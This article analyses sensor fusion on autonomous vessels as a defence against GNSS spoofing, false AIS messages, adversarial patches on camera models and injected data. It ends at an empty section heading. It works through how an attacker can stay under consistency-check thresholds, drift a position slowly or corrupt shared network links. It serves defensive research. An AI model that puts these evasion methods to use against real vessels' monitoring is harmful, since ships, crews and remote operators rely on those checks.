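# Sensor fusion as a defence against deception and cyber attack on autonomous vessels

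## How an autonomous vessel perceives, and how it can be deceived

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of a vessel's position or surroundings. Autonomous vessels, which navigate for at least part of a voyage without a person deciding each action, depend on it because no single instrument works in every condition at sea. Radar loses small boats among the waves, cameras fail in fog, and the identity messages that ships broadcast contain whatever the sender put into them. Fusion began as a remedy for these ordinary failures, but maritime security researchers now also propose it as a defence against people who try to deceive a vessel by faking its satellite positioning, inventing ships that do not exist or making its software misread a camera image.

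### Position and surroundings

A vessel has to maintain two running estimates. The first covers its own position, heading and speed, and the exact time. The second covers the contacts around it, meaning any nearby objects that a sensor or the fused system reports. Dimitrios Dagdilelis makes the same division in *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve*, between "position, navigation, and timing" and perception. His research is part of a Danish project built around the GreenHopper, a small harbour ferry in Aalborg that carries cameras, radars and lidars for unmanned operation. Errors in the two estimates can cause different accidents. A ship with a wrong position can run aground on a rock that its chart shows correctly, and a ship that knows its position to the metre can still hit a fishing boat that none of its sensors picked up.

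A vessel needs to know its own position to check other ships' reports against its radar and cameras. Radar and cameras locate an object relative to the vessel, by bearing and distance. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system in which ships report their identity, position, course and size, gives a latitude and longitude. To compare the two, software must subtract the vessel's own position from the reported one. If the vessel's own position is wrong by half a mile to the east, every AIS contact appears half a mile west of its radar echo, even if every other ship reported its position correctly.

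### What each source measures

The table lists the usual sources. The ranges for cameras, lidar and AIS are approximate because they depend on the lens, the mounting height and the weather.

| Source | What it provides | Useful range | What ordinarily defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine radar | Distance and bearing of anything that reflects microwaves | About 50 m to 20 nautical miles or more | Waves, rain, small or poorly reflecting boats, blind sectors behind masts |
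| Visible-light camera | Bearing, shape and colour | Hundreds of metres to several miles | Darkness, fog, glare, spray on the lens |
| Infrared camera | Bearing and heat contrast | Similar, by night as well | Heavy rain, fog, smoke, objects as cold as the sea |
| Lidar | Distance and shape, from laser pulses | Tens to hundreds of metres | Fog, rain, spray, anything blocking the beam |
| AIS | Another ship's report about itself | Around 20 nautical miles between ships | Ships with no transmitter or a silent one, wrong entries |
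| GNSS (satellite positioning such as GPS or Galileo) | Own position and time, to within metres | Nearly worldwide | Obstructed sky, reflected signals, weak reception |
| Inertial sensors | Own acceleration and rotation | None needed | Error that grows with time |
| Electronic chart | Stored depths, coastlines and marks | The charted area | Old surveys, missed updates, a wrong own position |

Radar does most of the long-range detection. It measures distance by timing an echo, which takes about 12 microseconds to return from one nautical mile away, and takes the bearing from the direction of the antenna. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets minimum detection ranges. Its provisions on *Range performance*, which date back to *Performance Standards for Navigational Radar Equipment* (1971), assume an antenna 15 metres above the sea and no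 clutter (unwanted echoes from waves or rain). Under those conditions, a radar had to show a ship of 5,000 gross tonnage at 7 nautical miles, a ten-metre boat at 3 and a navigational buoy at 2. IMO revised the requirements in *Adoption of the Revised Performance Standards for Radar Equipment* (2004). Radar standards now treat detection as a matter of probability, and a target should appear in at least eight of ten scans, with a false-alarm probability of one in ten thousand. Even a radar that is working properly therefore misses some objects and reports a few that are not there.

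A camera gives some idea of what an object is, which radar does not, but only at close range. If a camera's 60-degree view spreads over 1,920 pixels, a ten-metre boat at 3 nautical miles covers about three of them, too few for reliable classification. At 500 metres it covers nearly forty. For most of an approach, therefore, the camera provides little information about a small contact, and lidar provides none.

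Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so they are hard to interfere with by radio. However, they estimate movement by adding up measured accelerations, so a small constant error in acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An uncorrected error of one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity puts the position out by about 18 metres after one minute and by almost 1.8 kilometres after ten. Navigation systems normally use GNSS to correct this drift, so a false GNSS signal can corrupt the inertial estimate too.

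The table also does not show some dependence between instruments. *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) describes trials in which researchers degraded a range of shipboard sensors on purpose. Infrared images deteriorated roughly in proportion to the intensity of the rain, and an obstruction near the lidar cast a shadow in which detail disappeared. Electromagnetic interference aimed at the heading sensor, however, also disrupted the radar picture, which jittered and swung wildly on digital and analogue sets from different manufacturers. The radar's own echoes had not been tampered with, but the display relied on the heading sensor to orient them.

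### AIS is testimony

Radar detects a tanker by the echo from its hull, whereas an AIS message is sent by the tanker's own transmitter and usually takes its position from the tanker's own GNSS receiver. An installer enters the ship's dimensions, and the crew enters details such as the draught and destination. AIS is therefore the other ship's report about itself, and a receiving vessel is mistaken if it treats that report as its own observation. The report can be false because someone mistyped an entry, because interference caused the other ship's receiver to calculate a wrong position, or because someone fabricated the message for a ship that does not exist.

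Ordinary mistakes in AIS data are common enough to concern regulators. In February 2026 the 27 EU member states, the European Commission and several shipping bodies submitted a proposal to IMO to rewrite the guidance on using AIS, *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026). The *MSC submission on AIS data standardisation* (2026) gives the aim as more reliable and unambiguous data, and the remedies include modest changes such as having crews pick the draught from a preset list in a fixed format.

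A missing AIS message also proves little. The carriage rules in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) require AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, other cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards, and passenger ships of any size. Many yachts and small fishing boats are not covered, so a radar echo with no AIS message may come from a small boat that is complying with the rules.

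IMO has also allowed the VHF Data Exchange System as an alternative to AIS, under rules that it expects to enter into force on 1 January 2028. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the system adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. Authentication can establish who sent a message, but not whether the sender's satellite receiver had the right position.

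### Degrees of autonomy and the remote operator

How much of this a human being checks depends on how the vessel operates. For a review of its treaties, IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy, which IMO's *Autonomous shipping* sets out:

- Degree one: seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support.
- Degree two: people at another location control the ship, with seafarers on board who can take over.
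- Degree three: people at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- Degree four: the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

IMO described its list of degrees of autonomy as non-hierarchical and noted that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a single voyage, for instance under remote control while approaching a harbour and autonomously in open water.

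The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, uses "modes of operation" instead of the four degrees. The modes describe each function as autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board. The Code covers cargo ships and has applied on a non-mandatory basis since 1 July 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in 2032. Every ship under the Code should have a human master, who may work ashore in a remote operations centre if nobody is on board. Remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions, and the means of overriding the navigation system should be independent of it.

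A remote operator can help defend against deception, but less effectively than an officer on the bridge. The officer can look out of the window to check whether a tanker on the display exists, whereas the operator ashore sees only what the ship's sensors and data link deliver. An attack on either can therefore mislead both the operator and the autonomous system. Other channels of information may also be missing. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) notes that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret sound signals or a hail over VHF radio, which crews ordinarily use to ask each other what they are doing.

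### Forms of deception and their effects

Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing supplies a false signal or message that the receiver accepts as true. A jammed GNSS receiver tends to lose its position and raise an alarm, whereas a spoofed one keeps displaying a plausible position with nothing to mark it as wrong.

Other attacks target the trained models that interpret images and signals. An adversarial input is an image or signal deliberately altered so that a model misinterprets it, sometimes through changes too slight for a person to notice. An adversarial patch confines the alteration to one area of a scene. The patch can be a printed object, so the attacker may not need access to the vessel's computers. Attackers can also poison a model's training data by planting misleading examples in it, and the resulting fault remains when the model enters service.

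An attacker can also leave the sensors alone and inject false data into the ship's network, changing readings before they reach the software that uses them. Wright considers the most likely route to be insiders who introduce malicious code through software and firmware updates, and warns that such code can lie dormant until a certain date or until the ship reaches a certain position. He cites Stuxnet, a computer virus that kept centrifuge readings looking normal while it made the machines spin until they broke. Fusion that checks one sensor against another offers little protection if the attacker can edit all the readings where they are combined.

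The effect of an attack matters more to the navigator than the technique behind it. Wright distinguishes between making sensors report things that are not there, making them miss things that are, and disguising a threat as something harmless. A false position is a fourth effect.

An attack can create a ghost contact, a reported contact where no object exists. The vessel may then stop or turn unnecessarily, possibly into shallow water or the path of real traffic. An attack can also cause a miss, in which the system fails to report a real object and the vessel may collide with it. It can change an object's reported class. Under the collision regulations, a power-driven vessel normally keeps out of the way of a sailing vessel or one engaged in fishing, so a wrong class can reverse the decision about which vessel should give way. An attack can also shift the reported position of the vessel itself,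 with grounding as the main risk, or of a contact, so that a ship on a collision course appears to pass clear.

Few attacks can invent objects, hide them, misplace them and also disguise them as something else. A false AIS message can invent a tanker or misplace one, but it cannot remove the radar echo of a real hull. A patch may hide a boat from a camera's recognition software or make the software identify it as something else, but the radar still receives the boat's echo. Sensor fusion can be expected to help only because attacks have these limits.

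### One tanker, three levels of fusion

Suppose a tanker lies 4 nautical miles off the bow at dusk. The radar receives a strong echo on a bearing of 40 degrees, the camera records a dark shape with lights on nearly the same bearing, and an AIS message gives a name, the type "tanker" and a position 4.05 miles away. Designers can combine these three inputs at different stages.

In early fusion, software combines the raw sensor data before it tries to detect ships. It might overlay the radar returns on the camera's pixels, mark the AIS position on the same grid, and pass everything to one detector. This preserves faint evidence, so a weak echo and a dim smudge in the image, each too slight to count alone, may together reveal a boat. However, early fusion requires exact alignment in time and space, and corrupted data from one sensor mixes with good data from the start.

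In intermediate fusion, separate parts of a model first extract features from each source, such as edges and shapes from the image and patterns of reflection from the radar. The model then merges those features, often on a shared map seen from above, and decides from the merged version that there is a tanker ahead. The model learns in training how much weight to give each source. An engineer cannot easily determine that weighting, and the model may rely heavily on one sensor.

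Late fusion combines the sources after each has produced its own detections. The radar tracker reports an object at 4 miles, the camera's model reports "ship" on a bearing of 40 degrees, and the AIS receiver reports a tanker at 4.05 miles. The system then matches the three reports to one object and merges them. Late fusion loses evidence too weak for any single detector to accept, but the separate detections remain available for comparison. If AIS reports a tanker where the radar shows no echo, and a ship of that size should give a strong one, the system can detect the mismatch. Testing whether two sources agree as closely as their normal errors allow is called a consistency check.

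A system that cross-checks its sources still needs a rule for when they disagree. If it accepts only contacts that every source confirms, a lone false AIS message has no effect, but disabling the camera may be enough to hide a real ship. Accepting any contact that even one source reports makes real ships harder to hide but false ones easy to create.

### The claim and its counterclaim

*Securing our oceans*, a short account by Kimberly Tam of the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Plymouth, makes the case for sensor fusion as a defence. It reports on SeXTANt (Secure X Trustworthy AI Navigation), a project run by those two institutions and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, which published the account. The project grew out of SAIMAS (Secure AI within Maritime Autonomy Systems), earlier work on reducing the cyber vulnerabilities of AI on autonomous sea drones. Researchers manipulated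 a model trained to recognise a submarine into identifying it as an unrelated object, and Tam also shows a warship that a model misclassified as a person after adversarial manipulation. She concludes that relying on a single stream of input invites targeted attack, and that combining radar, cameras and other sensors "reduced errors, and the risk of intentional cyber-attacks".

With sensor fusion, an attacker must fool the camera, radar and AIS receiver at the same time, and the false readings must agree. But Tam reports neither error rates nor which attacks the fused system faced. The misread warship shows that a camera model is vulnerable on its own, but not how much a second sensor would have helped.

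According to University of Plymouth's *SAIMAS* page, SeXTANt ran from July 2024 to March 2025 and examined the security of the hosting environments in which the AI runs, "rather than concentrating on the security of the AI itself". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *SeXTANt (Secure X Trustworthy AI Navigation)* describes the same focus. Both also mention data fusion as a route to cyber resilience on uncrewed vessels and in remote operations centres. Plymouth researchers developed a method for this, Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), which raises or lowers confidence in a contact by cross-checking radar, AIS and camera. The project summaries do not support Tam's sentence, so support for it has to come from trials of methods like DFCR.

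The opposing view is that fusion does not by itself give robustness. Dagdilelis offers a loose parallel from crewed shipping. Ships have acquired ever more sensors and systems, yet European casualty statistics from 2014 to 2022 show no matching decline in accidents. He suspects that information overload on the bridge is the reason. That is a problem of human attention, and the statistics do not directly measure how software performs under attack, so the parallel supports only the point that extra instruments do not automatically make ships safer.

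A stronger objection is that a common cause, meaning one fault or attack that corrupts several sources at once, can spare the attacker from having to attack each sensor separately. Wide-area GNSS interference, such as ships have met near the Strait of Hormuz, can displace a vessel's own position and the AIS positions of its neighbours at the same time. A disturbed heading sensor can rotate an entire radar picture. The MASS Code's chapter on risk assessment, in IMO's committee report, calls for measures against foreseeable events that affect more than one system at the same time, and for independent layers of protection. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it, also does not have to defeat every sensor completely. It may be enough to keep each false reading within the error that the consistency check tolerates.

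## What theory says agreement between sensors can prove

Agreement between two sensors is evidence that both are right only if they would probably have disagreed had one of them been wrong. Control engineers and computer scientists derived exact limits from this idea well before anyone applied it to autonomous ships, mostly for industrial plants and land vehicles. The limits apply to any fusion software and depend on how many independent sources measure the same thing, how many of them an attacker can corrupt, and how large their ordinary errors are.

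### Voting among three detectors

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows the main effects. Suppose a vessel has three independent detectors that each decide whether a patch of sea contains an object. Each detector misses 10% of real objects and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty patches. The fusion software can report a contact when any one detector reports it, when at least two do, or only when all three do.

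Under the two-of-three rule, the system misses an object if at least two detectors miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. It raises a false alarm if at least two detectors raise one at once, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%. Both probabilities are well below those of a single detector.

An attacker who controls one detector can create a ghost contact by making it report an object in an empty patch, but only if at least one of the other two detectors gives a false alarm there. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The attacker can hide a real object by keeping the controlled detector silent, but only if at least one of the other two misses the object, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

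| Rule for reporting a contact | Misses without attack | False alarms without attack | Ghosts that succeed with one detector captured | Hiding attempts that succeed with one detector captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 100% | 1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 9.75% | 19% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 0.25% | 100% |

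An attacker who captures a vessel's only detector succeeds every time, whereas a vote among the three detectors stops about nine ghosts in ten and four hiding attempts in five. The attacked system still makes about twice as many errors as a single uncompromised detector would, but nobody on the vessel knows which of the three is uncompromised, so relying on that one alone is not an option in practice.

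Requiring more detectors to agree makes it harder for an attacker to create a ghost but easier to hide a real object. If a rule requires k of n detectors to report an object, an attacker has to capture k of them to be certain of creating a ghost. To be certain of hiding a real object, the attacker has to capture n − k + 1, which leaves fewer than k honest detectors to report it. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so only adding detectors can make both attacks harder. To stop an attacker who has captured q detectors from being certain of either, k must be larger than q and n − k must be at least q, so n must be at least 2q + 1.

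Waiting for a contact to persist also helps. If the software acts only on contacts that win the vote in at least three of five scans, attempts to create a ghost succeed about 0.8% of the time, and attempts to hide a real contact about 5%. These figures assume that errors in successive scans are independent, but often they are not. A wooden boat that reflects radar poorly in one scan will probably reflect it poorly in the next.

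### How many corrupted sources fusion can tolerate

The number 2q + 1 appears again when sensors report measurements rather than a yes or no. If several sources each determine the same quantity without measurement noise, and at most q of them are corrupted, the system needs at least q + 1 sources to detect the attack, because at least one uncorrupted reading then remains to conflict with the false ones. It needs at least 2q + 1 to correct the attack, because the uncorrupted sources must outnumber the corrupted ones. With two sources, one of them false, the software can detect the conflict but cannot determine which reading is correct.

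Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, derive both limits from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message when some of its symbols arrive wrong. Each sensor's record corresponds to one symbol, and d is the smallest number of sensors whose records would differ between any two true situations. An attacker must therefore alter at least d records to imitate a false situation perfectly, and altering fewer leaves a contradiction that the software can detect. If the attacker alters fewer than half of d, the records still match the truth better than any alternative, so the software can recover it. When every source can determine the quantity alone, d equals n.

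In one counterexample, two of five sensors are corrupted, and the software must decide between two possible situations. One sensor reads the same in both. Of the remaining four, two support the first situation and two support the second, so the software cannot tell which pair is corrupted. A better algorithm would not help, because the data fit both situations equally well.

Vessels move, and most of their sensors measure only part of what matters, so the simple count needs a more general form. Engineers call this problem secure state estimation. The state x is what the system has to estimate, for example the positions and velocities of nearby ships. In the basic noiseless model, the state changes according to x(t+1) = Ax(t), and the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t). The matrix A describes the motion, C describes what each sensor measures, and e is what the attacker adds, which is zero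 for uncorrupted sensors and can be any number for a corrupted one.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, show that q corrupted sensors can be corrected exactly when, for any two different states, more than 2q sensors give readings that distinguish between them over the period of observation. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, express the same requirement as 2q-sparse observability, where the remaining sensors must still determine the state after any 2q are removed. The factor of two arises because the attacker can corrupt q sensors, and a false state may also fit the readings if a different q sensors are assumed to be corrupted. Both states remain possible unless the other sensors can distinguish between them.

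No method can therefore guarantee the right answer once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Neither longer observation nor clever steering changes this limit. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if any feedback controller can stabilise such a system despite attacks on its sensors, an estimator can also recover the state. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) still gives half the sensors as the limit, and notes that the time needed to verify the conditions for a given system grows combinatorially with the number of sensors. This is a burden for a power grid with hundreds of sensors, but hardly for a vessel with a handful.

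When honest sensors outnumber corrupted ones, software can look for a group that agrees. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a simple method for N sensors measuring the same distance, of which at most q are corrupted. For every group of N − q sensors, the software computes the average and how far the most distant member lies from it. Because N is at least 2q + 1, every such group includes at least one honest sensor. The average of a group that agrees closely therefore cannot be far from the true distance, even if the group includes a corrupted sensor. The method limits the error that corrupted sensors can cause without having to identify them.

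*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) summarises what a system can still infer when it has enough sources to detect an attack but too few to correct it. If the remaining sensors determine the state after the removal of any q sensors, but not after every possible removal of 2q, the data leave a finite list of plausible states, one of which is true. If radar and AIS put the tanker in two different places and at least one of them is correct, the vessel can keep clear of both. This may require only a small detour in open water, but in a narrow channel there may be no course that is safe for every state on the list.

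A safety system built on these results also has less margin than estimation theory might suggest. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines monitors that override a learned controller when measurements indicate danger. The paper concerns mobile phone networks, but its reasoning applies to any monitor whose measurements can be attacked. An estimate can worsen gradually as an attack strengthens, while the guarantee that the monitor will intervene in time fails abruptly. For example, a small increase in estimation error could delay a warning until it is too late for a vessel to turn before another ship comes within half a mile.

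### A vessel's real redundancy

A vessel may carry a dozen instruments and still have only two independent measurements of a particular quantity. The table applies the counting limits to the earlier example of a tanker 4 nautical miles away. It assumes one radar, one camera and one AIS receiver, no two of which share a weakness.

| Quantity | Sources at 4 nautical miles | Most corrupted sources the system can detect | Most it can correct |
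|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing | Radar, camera, AIS | 2 | 1 |
| Range | Radar, AIS | 1 | 0 |
| Class | Camera, AIS | 1 | 0 |
| Name | AIS | 0 | 0 |

So the three-sensor vessel can outvote a false source only on bearing. If the AIS range is wrong, the software detects a conflict with the radar, but the camera can confirm only that there is a ship in that direction, not how far away it is. For a small boat without AIS, the vessel has two sources for bearing but only the radar for range, so the software would have no other range to compare with a false radar reading.

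A camera can estimate range, but poorly at this distance. One method is to measure the angle of the ship's waterline below the horizontal. For a camera 15 metres above the sea and a ship 3 nautical miles away, this angle is about 0.15 degrees, or five pixels in the 60-degree view described earlier. An error of one pixel therefore changes the range by about a fifth. The vessel can also manoeuvre and measure how the bearing changes, but this takes minutes and depends on the other ship holding its course. At close range, lidar adds another independent measurement of distance.

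Fawzi and colleagues prove that in almost all linear systems, the software can correct any number of corrupted sensors below half, which is the maximum possible. This looks more optimistic than the table, but "almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, in which every sensor responds at least slightly to everything. Real sensors have exact blind spots. A camera, for example, measures the same bearing for a tanker at 4 miles and one at 5 on the same line. An engineer has to allow for these blind spots when counting how many corrupted sensors a vessel can tolerate.

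The count is too pessimistic in another respect. It assumes the attacker can set a corrupted source to any value, but a false AIS message cannot remove a radar echo. It also leaves out prior knowledge. Fawzi and colleagues note that a designer could restrict the possible states to physically plausible ones, although they do not pursue the idea. For example, a tanker cannot travel at 60 knots or cross a sandbank. Such facts rule out some false explanations without another sensor.

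Corrupting all the sources at once is also possible in practice. The survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) says that fusion makes simple attacks on one sensor harder. It also describes researchers who used magnetic and acoustic interference against all three sensors from which a device calculated its orientation, and gained control of the estimated inclination. The attack required more equipment and careful sequencing, the sort of added difficulty that fusion can create.

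### Fusing ranges of possible values

Measurements contain errors, so even sensors that are neither faulty nor deceived rarely agree exactly. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) therefore represents each sensor's reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are wrong, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's algorithm finds the smallest and largest values covered by that many intervals and returns the range between them. *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that this range contains the true value whenever at most f sensors are wrong.

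Suppose the tanker's true bearing is 40 degrees. The radar reports 39 to 41, the camera 39.7 to 40.3 and AIS 39.5 to 40.5. To allow for one false source, the algorithm returns the span from the lowest to the highest bearing that at least two intervals cover, which is 39.5 to 40.5. If an attacker alters the AIS position so that it gives a bearing of 40.9 to 41.9, the AIS interval still overlaps the end of the radar's, and the fused result becomes 39.7 to 41. Software that rejects only intervals wholly outside the fused result will accept the false AIS report, even though it shifts the tanker's reported position sideways by about 180 metres. If the attacker had shifted the AIS interval slightly further, to 41.2 to 42.2, it would not have overlapped the radar's and the software would have rejected it.

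Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, analyse this kind of attacker, who stays just within the overlap to make the fused interval as wide as possible. They show that corrupting the most precise sensors can produce the widest possible interval, whereas corrupting the least precise ones does not increase the worst-case width. Likewise, in the tanker example, a corrupted radar, the least precise source, cannot stretch the fused interval beyond its original 1 degree, but a corrupted AIS report can stretch it to 1.3 degrees and a corrupted camera to 1.5. Ivanov and colleagues therefore advise designers to protect the most precise sensors first.

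They also found that the order of transmission matters when sensors share a network, because an attacker who transmits last can read all the honest measurements before choosing a false one. They calculated the expected width of the fused interval for three sensors, one of them attacked, with intervals 5, 11 and 17 units wide. It was about 10.8 units when the most precise sensor transmitted first and 13.6 when the least precise did. No order was best for every set of readings, but sending the precise measurements first never gave a larger average width in the cases they computed. They tested the approach in simulation and on a ground robot.

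With Marzullo's method, if a faulty sensor can also misreport its own precision, three sensors are not enough to guarantee that the fused interval is no wider than that of a correct sensor. Tolerating one such fault takes four. This matters for AIS because the sender's equipment sets the flag that gives the accuracy of its reported position. A receiving vessel is safer if it assigns its own error limits to AIS reports.

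A small change in one reading can also make the fused interval jump. In the tanker example, raising the lower end of the false AIS interval from 41 degrees to just above 41 lowers the upper end of the fused interval from 41 to 40.3. Rushby generally prefers a later variant, by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the output. This is useful for an autopilot, because a jump in a contact's estimated bearing can trigger a needless manoeuvre.

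A designer who uses intervals must also decide what the system should do when only part of an interval is unsafe. Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve that should open above a certain pressure. If only part of the measured interval lies above that limit, he would open the valve and accept that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. A vessel can likewise alter course if any position in the fused interval would lead to a collision. But an attacker who widens the interval can then make the vessel stop or turn without putting a false value at the centre of the estimate. Marzullo's method also leaves out yes-or-no sensors, so it can refine a contact's position but can't establish whether the contact exists. That still requires something like the vote among detectors.

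### The consistency check and its blind zone

The usual alternative to fixed intervals treats errors as random with a known spread. Suppose the error in a contact's AIS position has a standard deviation of 10 metres along each axis, east and north, and the error in its radar position has one of 30 metres. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with no constant bias, the difference between the two positions has a variance of 10² + 30², or 1,000 square metres, along each axis.

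If Δx and Δy are the differences to the east and north, the consistency check computes

D² = (Δx² + Δy²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²),

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. D² measures the disagreement relative to what honest errors would produce. For two honest sources it follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each axis. In 99% of cases its value is below 9.21. Multiplying 9.21 by 1,000 and taking the square root gives a distance of about 96 metres. If the software uses this threshold, it accepts pairs of reports that lie closer together than 96 metres and flags the rest.

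An attacker can exploit the accepted area. The next figures come from the same model and give the chance that a false offset passes one check:

| False offset added to one source | Chance of passing a single check |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 30 m | 96% |
| 50 m | 89% |
| 96 m | 43% |
| 150 m | 3% |

Offsets well below 96 metres usually go undetected. The threshold is not sharp, because ordinary measurement errors can cancel part of the false offset or add to it. A shift of 50 metres hardly matters for a ship passing at a mile, but in a harbour entrance it can put the vessel on the wrong side of a buoy.

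Tightening the threshold produces more false alarms. The threshold falls to 77 metres at 95% and rises to about 118 metres at 99.9%. A vessel that checks 50 contacts every three seconds performs 1,000 checks a minute, so ordinary errors would trigger about ten alarms a minute with a 99% threshold and about one with a 99.9% threshold. Designers therefore have a reason to choose a loose threshold, which lets an attacker introduce a larger error without raising an alarm.

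Improving a sensor shrinks the blind zone much only if that sensor is the less accurate one. Perfect AIS positions would lower the threshold from 96 metres to 91, while reducing the radar's error to 10 metres would lower it to 43. Radar error also grows with distance. A bearing error of half a degree amounts to about 8 metres at half a nautical mile and 65 metres at 4 nautical miles, so the same consistency check leaves a much larger blind zone around distant contacts.

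Repeating the check narrows the zone if the errors are independent from one scan to the next. The average difference over ten scans has a tenth of the variance, which brings the threshold down to about 30 metres. *Secure State Estimation* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) builds an estimator on this principle. With three sensors, one possibly corrupted, the algorithm runs a Kalman filter on each pair. A Kalman filter is the standard method of updating an estimate with each new noisy measurement. The algorithm accepts a pair if the squared gap between the readings and the estimate, averaged over a period of time, stays close to what sensor noise alone would produce.

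Every pair includes at least one honest sensor, so a false reading that pulls the estimate far from the truth also widens the gap between the estimate and the honest sensor's readings. Mishra and colleagues prove that over a long enough period, the average squared error almost certainly comes arbitrarily close to, or below, that of the least accurate honest pair. No estimator can guarantee a lower worst-case error, even when the corrupted sensor has been identified. However, because the guarantee covers only the average over time, it doesn't rule out a brief large error just before a collision.

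Averaging is of limited use in practice because it does not remove constant errors, which can arise without any attack. An AIS position is that of the ship's satellite antenna, often near the stern on a tanker, while the radar's strongest echo may come from another part of the hull. On a ship 250 metres long, the two can be more than 100 metres apart. AIS messages include the antenna's distances from bow and stern so that receivers can correct for this, but the correction works only if the installer entered those distances properly. The software therefore has to allow for constant differences with a wider tolerance.

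### Slow drift

An attacker who knows the threshold can add the offset gradually, making each false reading only slightly different from the last. This works because software often compares a new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones, and if it has accepted false readings, the prediction is false too.

A simple filter might estimate the vessel's position along one axis by taking a satellite reading every second and moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards it. If a false signal drifts by half a metre per second, the gap between reading and estimate settles at 5 metres, because a tenth of that gap is the half metre the signal moves each second. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, a 99% check tolerates gaps of about 26 metres. The drift therefore rarely triggers the check, and after ten minutes the estimated position is almost 300 metres out.

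An independent source makes drift much easier to detect. Suppose the vessel also fixes its position by matching radar echoes to a charted coastline, with the 30-metre error used above, and keeps this fix separate from the satellite position. A drift of half a metre per second then reaches the 96-metre threshold in a little over three minutes. After five minutes the drift is 150 metres, and only 3% of checks would pass. If the software instead blends the radar fix into the same running estimate and gives it little weight, much of that protection is lost.

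Inertial sensors may not expose a slow false drift in position. A drift of 300 metres in ten minutes is well within what the small accelerometer error described earlier can produce. The navigation filter may therefore attribute the difference to the accelerometer and "correct" a healthy instrument to match the false signal. Researchers have demonstrated drift attacks on the fused positioning of road vehicles, which have better inertial data per metre travelled than most ships.

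Software can look for small gaps that persist in the same direction. In the example, if errors from one second to the next are independent, the average of 100 gaps has an uncertainty of 1 metre, so a steady gap of 5 metres would stand out. The attacker can respond by slowing the drift. At 0.05 metres per second, the gap falls to half a metre, but moving the vessel 300 metres then takes an hour and forty minutes, which may be longer than the attacker has in confined waters.

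### Common causes

All these results assume that sources fail independently. Marzullo states this requirement explicitly, and the voting example multiplies probabilities, which is valid only for independent errors. Ordinary weather breaks the assumption. Suppose each detector misses 5% of objects in good conditions and 55% in bad ones, and conditions are bad 10% of the time. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the two-of-three rule now misses 6.4% of objects instead of 2.8%, and the any-one rule misses 1.7% instead of 0.1%. Most of these misses occur in bad weather, when a remote operator's camera view is also at its worst.

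An attacker looks for something that, like bad weather, affects several sources at once. In the counting limits, q is the number of sources the attacker can corrupt, not the number of separate attacks. Fawzi and colleagues count an attack on the link between a sensor and the computer as an attack on the sensor. If the radar and the camera send their data through one network switch, an attacker who controls the switch can corrupt both and outvote AIS, the third source. Against this attacker, the vessel has only two independent measurements of bearing, although the fusion system counts three.

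Satellite positioning is the most awkward shared dependency. If only the vessel's own receiver is wrong, all the AIS contacts shift by the same amount from their radar echoes. This is a useful clue, since separate faults on a dozen ships would be unlikely to produce a uniform shift. If interference displaces all the receivers in an area by the same amount, however, the errors cancel when the software subtracts one position from another, and the relative positions come out correct. AIS and radar then agree about the surrounding ships even if the vessel is heading for a shoal. Ships at sea have also reported false AIS positions across whole areas in less uniform patterns, which this cancellation would not conceal.

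A false clock can cause a similar problem, because fusion software has to compare measurements made at the same moment. A contact approaching at 40 knots relative to the vessel covers about 20 metres a second, so a timing error of five seconds makes measurements appear to disagree by about 100 metres, enough to exceed the threshold in the example. The vessel may then reject genuine reports, or an engineer may widen the tolerance to stop the alarms. Many ships take their time from GNSS, so a single false signal can disturb both position and timing.

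The fusion computer combines the sensor data and sends the result to a display. Additional sensors do not help against an attacker who controls this computer, unless another computer compares them separately. A compromised display can mislead a remote operator even if the vessel's own software has the correct picture. The operator could check the display against a raw radar or camera feed that reaches the shore by another route, but a feed that passes through the same display system would not be independent.

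## How much fusion reduces errors when nobody is attacking

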